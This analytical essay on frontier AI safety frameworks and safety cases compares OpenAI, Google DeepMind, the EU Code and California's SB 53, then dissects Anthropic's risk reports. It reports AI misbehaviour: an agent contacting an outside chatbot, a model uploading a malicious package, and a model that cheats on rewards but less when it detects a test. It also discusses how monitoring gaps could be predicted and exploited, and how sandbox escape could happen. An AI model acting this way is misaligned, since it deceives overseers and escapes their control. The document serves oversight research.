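The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. OpenAI will not deploy a model with a "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". For a "Critical" capability, safeguards must also sufficiently minimize the risks during development, even if the company does not plan to release the model. An internal group of leaders recommends which safeguards are necessary, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

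This is an outcome claim without a number, and it has at least two plausible meanings. In the worked example with 20 attempts a year, the unguarded chatbot added 0.099 successful attacks a year and the guarded one added 0.025. Two reviewers could agree about all the evidence and both quote the framework, but still disagree about whether the safeguards are sufficient. One could say that the safeguards have removed three-quarters of the added risk. The other could say that one extra attack every 40 years, with 10,000 deaths on average, is nowhere near sufficient.

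Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to requiring a safety case by name. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" can go to general release only after a governance body inside the company finds its safety case adequate. The case must show that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. *All the lab's AI safety plans* notes that Google also names in advance the councils that approve its response when a model reaches an alert threshold. A safety case has to set out its reasoning, so reviewers can challenge it, but the company still decides what level of risk is acceptable.

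OpenAI's condition for Critical models became important in August 2026, when preliminary evidence suggested that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached that level for cyberattacks. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence that its models behave as intended. It also promised to extend the framework. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), most of the framework's text dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

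OpenAI now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training. "Stronger" here means stronger than the company required before, so the claim can be true at any level of risk. The monitoring rules it announced are much more specific. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags something concerning. If a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers the highest level of alert, staff have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

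### A safety case for a training run

A month later, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They call for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case.

卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the documentation has to cover how the company trains the model to behave as intended and how it contains and monitors the model.

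- **Training.** People and automated tools review the training data and improve the graders that hand out rewards. AI agents look for faulty exercises in which a model could score well by cheating. Researchers also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- **Containment.** OpenAI hardens both the sandbox (the restricted environment in which a model runs) and the computers underneath it. Red teams keep attacking them, and the company keeps records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter.
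- **Monitoring.** Monitors have to catch a high proportion of known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically.

Most of these requirements apply to components, and some are easy to test. For example, an engineer can trigger an alert, leave it unanswered and see whether the run stops. The phrase "known kinds" limits what the monitoring can support, because a developer can measure recall only on misbehaviour it has examples of. To support a claim that the run is safe, the developer also has to argue in the documentation that no unknown kind of misbehaviour would do serious damage.

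Someone from another team then looks for holes in the argument, assesses the risk independently, and writes up both in a dissent report. The training team has to reply. The dissenter's role is close to that of the challenger Barrett and colleagues proposed. The documentation next goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

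The veto makes it easier to stop a run than to approve one. Suppose the argument has a fatal flaw and each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of spotting it. If they read independently, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one does. But they all read the same document and the same dissent, so they may well miss the same flaw, and the chance would then be closer to 50%. Vetoes also stop sound runs. If each reviewer independently rejects one sound run in ten, the company will stop 27% of them.

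The guidelines also make the senior leader in charge of a run answerable for its safety documentation, which counts in that person's performance review. Auditors get enough access to check the contents. If a problem emerges that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole, the company has to start a plan for pausing every run that relies on that argument. This rule, which many safety cases lack, means the written assumptions still have some effect after approval. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

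The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because, it says, new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. A run can therefore go ahead with documentation that falls short of a safety case. The guidelines specify who can stop the run, but leave those people to decide what counts as "safe enough".

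A training run has no users and takes place on the company's own research computers, so the natural top-level claim is that the model will do no serious harm during training. That claim is easier to support than one about a year of public use. Starting a safety case this early partly answers the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases begin too late. It is still open to their objection to separate safety cases for single stages of training, because a model could be harmless throughout a well-contained run and still learn behavior that could cause harm after release.

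The written dissent depends on people feeling free to write it. In early October, a few days after the guidelines appeared, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct in how the three handled information. It did not link the dismissals to their contacts with outside auditors. Whichever account is right, a dissent report is weaker evidence if its writer fears for their job.

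### Thirty-five seconds

In November 2026, OpenAI described its safeguards at every stage of a model's life in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞, the stages are research, use by OpenAI's own staff and public release. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short of OpenAI's standard, the company may stop training or hold back a release.

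The argument changes from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI relies on containment and monitoring, because it does not think it can yet count on a model's training to prevent harm. It keeps the model off the internet behind several barriers, and groups of its strongest models try to break through them. Once staff start using a model for real work, the model can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. Containment then supports little of the argument, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour, classifiers and monitoring. After release, it adds investigations of users, which can combine evidence from several accounts.

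The developer moves from what Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues call a control argument towards a trustworthiness argument. Evidence from one stage therefore supports only part of the argument for the next. For example, a year without an escape from the sandbox is weak evidence of how a model will behave once it works outside it.

The most precise promise in the account is that a system called the Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is a good component claim because anybody with access can test it, and the mechanism does not depend on each researcher building an off switch into their own program.

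The system claim would be about the time from the start of dangerous behaviour to the stop. Adding the August targets to the switch's 35 seconds, it can take a little over an hour to stop the work after a monitor surfaces a concern, and the switch accounts for about 1% of that. OpenAI is working to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but this would barely shorten the total, which is counted only from when a monitor notices something. In September, a training agent found a way to contact an outside chatbot. Monitors picked it up within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours.

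### Europe asks for a justification, California for disclosure

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. A company that signs it may develop, sell or use such a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. These risks include help with weapons and cyberattacks, loss of control, and large-scale manipulation.

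This is an outcome claim, but the Code also regulates how a company reaches it. The company has to define measurable tiers of risk in advance, based at least on what the model can do, and explain how it will use them to judge whether the risk is acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected. In its report to the EU's AI Office, it must justify its conclusion in detail and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

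The last requirement is especially useful because the developer in the running example would have to write something like "this conclusion fails if a novice can get six usable answers in two months, or if more than 20 people a year attempt an attack." An outsider could test the first condition and argue about the second. The Code still lets the company choose how much risk is acceptable, although the AI Office can question that choice.

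California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and they must not make materially false or misleading statements about the risk. The law has no provision that forbids a release because the risk is too high.

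*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the law was designed to produce evidence. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it lets public bodies check what the companies say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

A company can therefore comply with SB 53 by doing what it wrote, so each company sets the level of its own claims. If its framework sets a limit of 1 in 20, California can check whether the company stayed within it. If the framework requires "sufficient" safeguards, California has to show that the company did not make the judgment it described, which is much harder. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to prefer vague wording. Ziosi and colleagues list the amount of detail in frameworks among the choices that California still has to make.

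The best-known company policies are also separate from the documents written for compliance. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other laws, and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI also separated the two in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including internal practices that go beyond the law. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the legal obligations for released models and, in some cases, models used internally. The September guidelines on training runs therefore seem to fall largely outside the document that regulators would enforce. The ban on misleading statements might still apply to what a company says about its voluntary policies.

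Britain has no comparable law for AI, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers.

| Text | What has to be true | Level of claim | Evidence it accepts | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | Under 1 in 20 restricted queries answered; lies in under half of MASK cases | Component | Test scores | Anyone with the test |
| Anthropic, for the industry | Catastrophe does not become significantly more likely | Outcome | A "strong argument" | Open, since it is a recommendation |
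| Anthropic, for itself | Named safeguards exist; it describes sabotage capabilities and monitoring | Below component, or disclosure | Risk reports | Anthropic, with outside reviewers |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Risks are sufficiently minimized | Outcome | Tests of capabilities and safeguards | OpenAI's leaders |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Severe risks are at an acceptable level | Outcome | A safety case | Internal councils |
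| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risks are acceptable, with a margin | Outcome | Risk tiers and a written justification | The developer, answerable to the AI Office |
| SB 53 | The developer follows its published framework | Set by the developer | Published and confidential disclosures | The developer, then California |

### Pass marks against outcome standards

A pass mark is useful mainly because the company sets it before it knows the result. By the time a model is ready for release, the company has spent heavily on it and rivals may be about to launch theirs. Under that pressure, the company can start to interpret "sufficiently minimized" more loosely, but "fewer than 1 in 20" still means what it did a year earlier. An outsider can also repeat the test, and an employee who wants to object can cite a number.

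But a company that has to pass a particular test will train its models to pass it, and the score may improve more than the safety does. Tests also go out of date, as Anthropic's fixed set of hacking requests did once Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially all of them. A pass mark can also be too strict, blocking a model that answers 6% of restricted queries but has no useful knowledge about weapons.

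An outcome standard avoids these problems because it is defined by the outcome people care about. It applies to dangers nobody had thought of when the company wrote the framework, and the company can use whatever evidence is best at the time.

Nuclear safety cases have to meet an outcome standard too, but the operator makes the argument and somebody else decides whether it is good enough. AI companies have mostly adopted the standard without having an outsider judge the argument. A company that sets the standard, collects the evidence and decides whether it is sufficient can be honest and still be too easily persuaded. Most of the objections to outcome standards in these frameworks are really objections to companies judging their own arguments, and they would be weaker if a regulator with its own experts had to agree. A regulator would still face all the difficulties of estimating attempts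 and damage, but it would have less to gain from a low estimate.

"Significantly more likely" also needs a baseline. Suppose the baseline is the surveyed experts' median of 0.3% a year for a major human-caused epidemic, and a 10% increase counts as significant. A developer could then add just under 0.03 percentage points, or about one in 3,300, without crossing the threshold. That is some 3,000 times the limit in the running example's outcome claim. Ten successive models that each raised the risk by just under 10% would together multiply it by about 2.6, yet every developer could truthfully say that its own model had added little to the risk that existed before its release.

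A developer can combine the two designs by deriving the pass mark from the outcome, as the satellite's engineers did. It would first state how much added risk it accepts, then how many usable answers a novice could get without exceeding that risk, and then how often each classifier may miss. Anyone could check the last number by testing, and critics could challenge the steps that led to it. The derivation would depend on uncertain estimates, as the uplift model does. Unlike a bare mark of 1 in 20, it would let people see when the mark should change, for example because more people had started trying to make weapons.

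### Changes of level inside a framework

Companies already connect the two designs but often don't state the connection. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat. Many of the routine tests for that threshold are automated and involve no novices. A low score supports the claim about novices only with the side-claim that the questions track what a novice would need. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues showed that quiz results and practical results can differ widely.

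The same thing happens when a developer decides whether to release a model. The framework requires low risk, while the tests measure how often safeguards block a given set of attacks. Inferring low risk from those results requires all the estimates in an uplift model. Anyone who concludes directly from "the safeguards performed well" that "the risks are sufficiently minimized" has made those estimates implicitly.

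Anthropic's weapons commitment involves a similar unstated step, from the existence of protections to their adequacy. The company can also change what triggers a commitment. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic discloses revised thresholds for automating AI research and for helping to develop novel biological and chemical weapons. There may be good reasons for these changes, but a model that stays below a new threshold may not be below the old one.

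A threshold can also describe a whole research effort rather than a single model. Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, which no test of a single model can measure. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said it believed that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.

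Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic was also being cautious, since it could have waited until a released model met the threshold. But someone who read only the system card would have concluded that the company had not yet reached the threshold, while someone who read the filing would have concluded that it had.

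## How do published risk reports get from evidence to a verdict?

In its risk reports, Anthropic has to connect test results to a claim about outcomes, usually worded with a phrase such as "very low". Some of the steps in between are measured directly, some are inferred from tests of something similar, and others rest on the judgment of people who know the models well. Anthropic's August 2026 argument about misaligned models and its February 2026 argument about automated research both start with measurements and end with judgments.

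### Dividing up the risk of misalignment

The August report is 186 pages long and covers Anthropic's models as of July 15. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi goes through the report's argument claim by claim and disputes much of it.

The chapter on misalignment covers models that deliberately misuse their access to an organisation's systems or decisions. It assesses Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model, known only as Model 2, that Anthropic keeps for internal use. Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it. This definition includes computations that nobody can observe, so Anthropic is trying to estimate the harm from something it may be unable to see.

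Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe. A model could do poor work across safety research or sabotage particular projects. It could hide backdoors in code for future misaligned models to use, or poison future models' training data. It could copy itself to outside computers or keep unauthorised copies running inside the company. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

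Anthropic then distinguishes misalignment it already knows about from severe misalignment it has not discovered. It divides the undiscovered kind into "pervasive" misalignment, which would show up across a broad range of situations, and "context-dependent" misalignment, which would appear only in some. For each of the three resulting kinds,

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated.

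As thezvi points out, the formula is true by definition. The argument depends on the values of the factors, which Anthropic gives in words, through eight claims that also cover what the formula leaves out.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Measured in tests, then inferred for real work |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Observed behaviour, then a judgment about how much harm it could do |
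| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Inferred from earlier models, experiments and alignment tests |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Mostly judged from experience, with less confidence than Claim 3 |
| 5. Anthropic would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Monitors measured in tests, the rest inferred |
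| 6. Anthropic would be somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment | Judged |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Judged |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose is low | Judged |

Claim 7 is the side-claim that the list of pathways is complete. Anthropic supports it essentially by saying that it thought hard about what could go wrong and found these eight. thezvi objects that a developer's success against eight dangers it prepared for is little evidence of how it would cope with one it had not thought of. This objection is strong when the danger might come from something that can plan. Still, because Anthropic has published the list, critics can point out any pathway they think is missing.

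### Why so much depends on Claim 1

Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to undermine the oversight that the company relies on to test the model and limit the harm it does. In the company's tests, its models did badly at reasoning without writing the steps down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only at selected moments.

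Most of the other claims rely on Anthropic having looked for severe misalignment and not found it. This is good evidence only if the misalignment would have been visible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor initially sees a 10% chance that a model has severe pervasive misalignment. If a misaligned model that cannot hide its misalignment would fail the alignment tests 95% of the time, a clean result lowers that probability to about 0.5%. If a misaligned model that can hide it would fail only 20% of the time, the same result lowers the probability only to about 8%.

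Covert capabilities would also make monitoring less effective, so they affect two of the three factors in Anthropic's formula. The next table works through the invented example. Where a cell has two values, the second applies if Claim 1 is false.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Chance of catastrophe if nobody intervenes | Share unmitigated | Risk per million if Claim 1 is true | Risk per million if Claim 1 is false |
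|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% or 50% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.5% or 8% | 1 in 100 | 50% or 90% | 25 | 720 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 20% or 40% | 1 in 10,000 | 20% or 80% | 4 | 32 |
| **Total** | | | | **29** | **753** |

The total risk is about 26 times as high if Claim 1 is false. Somebody who is 90% confident in Claim 1 should put the risk at about 101 per million, and about three-quarters of that comes from the 10% chance that the claim is wrong. Better evidence for Claims 2 to 6 would change this person's estimate only a little until they were more confident in Claim 1.

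Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail without Claim 1, and lists it among the things it worries it got wrong. Claim 1 is hard to test because a model that was good at hiding its abilities might do badly on a test of them, and models might recognise the tests.

The tests depend heavily on the reasoning that models write before they act, but Anthropic reports problems that make this reasoning less trustworthy. Errors in training exposed the written reasoning to the process that calculated rewards in some episodes, including 5.1% of those for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. This exposure can teach a model to write reasoning that earns a good score. Anthropic believes the exposure made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor.

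The other reason comes from an incident in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic found that the model had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation, but its actions were consistent with knowing it was on the real internet. The incident shows that somebody who believes a model's written reasoning could be wrong about what the model knows, though it doesn't show that a model could conceal a long and complicated plan.

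Some of the older support for Claim 1 has also had to be replaced. In February, Anthropic's argument about sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 relied partly on the model's limited reliability in complex tasks and limited ability to carry out long software projects. Those limits would make any elaborate plot likely to fail, whether or not the model could hide it, but they become weaker evidence as models become more capable.

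An experiment in the August report supports Claim 1 but makes Claim 4 look weaker. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue rewards by cheating. The model cheated more often when the situation included a grader or a reward, and seemed fairly well behaved otherwise. When the researchers described one of the tests as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less, often explaining in its reasoning that this was the behaviour being tested for. Its misalignment therefore depended on context, and a test could easily have missed it. But the model revealed its strategy in its written reasoning, as expected under Claim 1.

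### Getting caught at least once

Claim 5 is the closest the August argument comes to a calculation. It concerns harm that Anthropic could still reverse, caused by models at work inside the company. The argument is that a model would have to try many times to do catastrophic harm. Some attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models, monitoring would detect at least one, and staff would then prevent the rest.

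This reasoning is attractive because the monitors don't have to be very good. Suppose a developer checks a random 1% (an invented figure) of what its models do. By the rule of three, it has a 95% chance of checking at least one harmful event once about 300 have occurred. If the monitor recognises only 80% of the harmful events it checks, the number rises to about 375. If a second filter, meant to remove false alarms, also discards half of the harmful events the monitor recognised, it rises to about 750.

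All these figures assume the events are independent. If the developer samples whole sessions, and a model makes all 300 attempts in a single session, the chance of checking any of them is 1%. If the model spreads them over 30 sessions, the chance is 26%. If every attempt happens where no monitor runs, 300 attempts are no easier to notice than one. Anthropic accepts that a model with enough knowledge of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in its monitoring. thezvi suggests giving everything a small random chance of being checked, however harmless it looks, so that no gap would be completely safe for a model to use.

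Anthropic has measured parts of this chain. It tested its monitors on examples of misbehaviour, and thezvi calls their first stage mostly excellent. The second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it discarded most of the correct alarms too. Someone from METR looked for ways around the monitoring and found several new weaknesses. It is only mildly reassuring that these were less severe than the ones Anthropic already knew about.

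Nobody has measured how often a misaligned model would try, because Anthropic has no known example of the kind of model it is worried about. Anthropic also cannot test in advance whether staff would understand an alert correctly and find every related attempt. If each of the four links has a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, all four hold only 66% of the time, and about a third of the harm would remain even though it was "likely to be mitigated."

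The chain is also little use against an action that a model needs to take only once. In its pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic (2025) found its evidence more reassuring about drawn-out plots than about one-off actions, and was only "moderately confident" in its main claims. In the August report, Anthropic makes a separate argument about harm it could not reverse, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, and concludes that it would probably catch and contain this too. thezvi is unconvinced, and the monitors need to be much more reliable here because they have to work the first time.

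### A test that stopped ruling anything out

Anthropic's argument about automated research is simpler. The danger is that AI takes over research and development and progress then becomes too fast to control. In February 2026 the company rated the risk "very low" because it thought Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate all the work that research in an important field requires.

One of its tests was meant only to rule out the possibility that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher, which a score below 0.6 would have done. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. The test could therefore no longer support the conclusion that the model was below that level, but the score did not show that the model had reached it.

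The verdict then rested partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff, in which none of the 16 people thought the model met the bar. If they had been a random sample of a large group of well-informed staff, this would show with 95% confidence that no more than 17% of the group would have said yes. But the survey measured opinion, and all 16 could have made the same mistake.

METR reviewed this argument in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support its verdict. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, the questions had framing problems, and METR's earlier research had found that people are badly calibrated when they answer similar surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. If that answer was to the question about the bar, leaving it out gives 15 noes out of 15 and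 raises the upper bound only from 17% to 18%, while counting it as a yes raises the bound to 26%.

METR's objection to the logic is more serious. AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it. If a model does 80% of the work on a project almost instantly, and people need as long as before for the other 20%, the project takes a fifth of the time, even though the model cannot completely replace a single researcher. Doubling the pace would require the model to take over only half the work. So even if all 16 staff members were right, their answers would not rule out the acceleration that makes this threat worrying.

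METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. But by May it could also draw on its own tests of the model, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field.

That is a sensible conclusion about the model, but it doesn't fix the February argument, since some of this evidence existed only because Anthropic had already released the model. A board deciding before release cannot use evidence that nothing happened afterwards. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, reviewed the planned changes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, and did not change its judgment.

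In August, Anthropic raised its verdict on this risk to "low", with less confidence than before. It had also introduced a harder test, which measures how often a model can find the underlying cause of problems that its staff had already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. On the rest, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 50.3% and Model 2 62.8%. The company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

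This again provides a measurement that can support the conclusion, at least until a model gets close to 85%. But the 85% figure is still a judgment. Finding the cause of an old problem is only part of a researcher's job, and a model with a much lower score could speed up research considerably by doing other parts, so METR's objection applies to the new test too.

### What reviewers can agree to

The reviewers of the 2025 pilot report had been less critical. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published it with reviews by an internal team and METR. Both reviewers accepted the assessment that sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not fully negligible, although they doubted parts of the argument and the evidence. Bowman and colleagues called the document a risk report because it did not argue that Anthropic had achieved a level of risk set in advance. It was therefore easier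 to endorse than a full safety case would have been, because reviewers did not have to agree on an acceptable level of risk.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the pilot's conclusion would extend beyond the two models to future models within a specified scope. This is an inference from models the company had tested to models it had not yet built, so it depends on how narrowly the scope restricts what those models can do.

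METR agreed with the verdict in both reviews, but the February review shows that such agreement can be very weak evidence that the report's argument is sound. An expert may think a model is safe for reasons that are not in the developer's report. A regulator who hears that "METR agrees the risk is very low" should also ask whether METR thought the evidence in the report was enough to support that conclusion.

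For one of its earlier reviews, METR had material that the public did not: five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of the report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This made METR a better-informed critic, but some of its confidence may rest on material that other readers can't check. METR says it tries to point out where non-public evidence affected its conclusions.

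The argument under review can also change during the review. METR (2026) assessed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3, because Anthropic was expected to revise the public text. Keeping both reviews available lets readers judge whether the original argument was good enough when Anthropic first relied on it.

The eight-claim argument in the August report has had less outside scrutiny. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of risk reports, but The Next Web reports that the trust had not asked for one. The August report includes a review by Claude. One of Claude's concerns was that Anthropic may have shaped its models to do well on the alignment tests used as evidence for Claim 3. Claude is not an independent reviewer of a report about itself, but readers can judge this objection on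 its merits, and thezvi raised it too.

### What "very low" commits a developer to

The final step in each of these arguments turns several claims into one or two words. Over ten months, Anthropic described the risk from misaligned or sabotaging models as follows:

| Date | Main models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
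| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

thezvi finds no strict definition of "low" or "very low" in the August report, and thinks "medium" might be a better description. As with the "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs, two people could accept the same word while one of them thought that the yearly risk was one in 1,000 and the other thought it was one in a million.

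The August verdict is only loosely tied to the argument for it. Anthropic says its claims "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The choice was cautious, and Bloomfield's formula shows that the extra doubt is a good reason to expect more risk. But a reader cannot tell how much doubt it takes to move from one rating to the next.

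Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low, and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so thezvi argues that the overall risk could not be "very low". Anthropic could reply that "very low" describes only misalignment that arises by itself, since it uses Claim 8 to justify leaving the engineered kind out of the analysis. If Anthropic had given numbers, it could have added the two risks and avoided the confusion.

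The verdicts in the table also don't all cover the same thing. The February definition of sabotage included a model inadvertently distorting safety research, while the August chapter excludes honest mistakes and careless code. The verdict therefore rose from "very low" to "low" even though the definition became narrower, so a reader who compares only the words would probably underestimate the change.

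Anthropic also uses the same terms to rate two kinds of risk. "Marginal" risk is what its models add to the risk from other developers' systems, and "absolute" risk is what the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices. If five companies offer equally dangerous chatbots, removing one may make almost no difference to an attacker, who can use the other four. The marginal risk of each would then be very low, even if the absolute risk were high.

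In the August chapter on biological weapons, Anthropic estimates that a given group has a 1% to 10% chance of attempting to make a novel weapon, that an attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success, and that the chance per decade that somebody then uses the weapon is 5% to 20%. Multiplying these gives between one in 200,000 and one in 500 for each group. For ten groups the range is one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade, the same as the range of overall estimates that thezvi discusses. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom. Anthropic calls the scenario highly unlikely, but a one in 50 chance per decade of something far worse than Covid-19 would justify a lot of spending on prevention.

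thezvi thinks that several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance that somebody uses a weapon they have succeeded in making. Anyone can repeat the multiplication with different inputs, which is impossible with a verdict of "low".

A verbal verdict can still commit a developer if it comes with conditions. In February, for example, Anthropic said it would consider harm from sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in checking what they did. It would consider the harm highly plausible if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, although this would also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring.

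An outsider with access to the company could check which example was closer to the truth. thezvi infers from the August report that people no longer do most of Anthropic's internal code reviews, which would be a move toward the second example. Anthropic's April update on Mythos Preview went further by including a section on observations that could change its assessment. Its verdict, "higher than for previous models", is also easier to test than "very low" alone, because someone can run the same tests on the old and new models and see whether the new one is more capable of sabotage or more inclined to it.

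"Low" on its own is almost impossible to refute, because a year without a catastrophe is consistent with any of the levels under discussion. If a catastrophe did happen, Anthropic could truthfully reply that unlikely events sometimes happen. Anthropic had already called this risk "low" in the Mythos 5 system card in June, two months before the risk report's change of wording drew attention. No observation in between could have shown either word to be wrong.

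METR reached a different kind of verdict when it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together for the period from February 16 to March 16, 2026. Its main finding, according to URIBurner's machine-generated summary, *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), was that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's permission, but not to make it highly robust.

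Specific evidence could change each part of this finding. A company could dispute the means by showing that its agents cannot access enough computing power, or the opportunity by showing that its monitors would notice. An agent that kept running despite determined attempts to shut it down would refute the part about robustness. METR had some relevant measurements. Monitors caught more than 80% of attempts in artificial scenarios, and agents scored about 72% on a test of subversion, compared with about 90% for human experts. METR also looked at 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour.

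These results don't determine how likely a rogue deployment is, and the catch rate might be lower for real attempts than for staged ones. METR also left out the possibility that AI undermines human control indirectly. Anthropic's "low" verdict covers more of these indirect routes, since two of its eight pathways are about sabotaging or neglecting safety research, but the evidence for those pathways depends heavily on Claim 1.

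## When a safeguard or an assumption fails, which claims fall with it?

A developer may discover that part of the argument behind a verdict of "low" was wrong, even though a year without a catastrophe can't refute the verdict itself. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a fault of this kind in its safeguards against biological weapons and changed a verdict it had published six months earlier.

When a safeguard or assumption fails, the claims above it lose support but aren't necessarily false. If the input classifier in the running example turned out to be worthless, the developer would have less reason to believe that novices cannot get usable answers, but the claim might still be true because the chatbot might refuse every request.

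### How a failure travels upward

| What goes wrong | In the running example | Effect on the claims |
|---|---|---|
| A component claim is false | The input classifier misses 0.3% of harmful requests instead of 0.1% | The claims above it lose support, unless they left room for the error |
| The component claim is true, but the step to the system claim fails | The classifier is accurate, but a new voice service doesn't use it | The test result stands and the system claim loses its support |
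| The argument never included the route to harm | The developer considered the public but forgot its own contractors | Claims about the listed routes stand, but the outcome claim loses its support |
| The failure also removes the evidence that would have revealed it | One setting turns off both the classifier and its logs | The developer goes on believing all the claims |

A false claim about one component may have little effect on the system claim. In the earlier contract for the output classifier, about 0.105% of harmful requests got past both classifiers, nearly all of them through a 0.1% gap in coverage. If the input classifier's true miss rate is three times the claimed rate, the total rises only to 0.115%, whereas a gap three times as large raises it to about 0.305%. A developer can calculate in advance which component errors would leave its system claim true.

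If a safety case omits a route to an attack, accurate estimates for the other routes don't make up for the omission. Suppose three listed routes each add one in 100 million to the yearly probability of an attack, and an unlisted route adds one in a million. Perfect safeguards on the three listed routes would reduce the total probability by only 3%.

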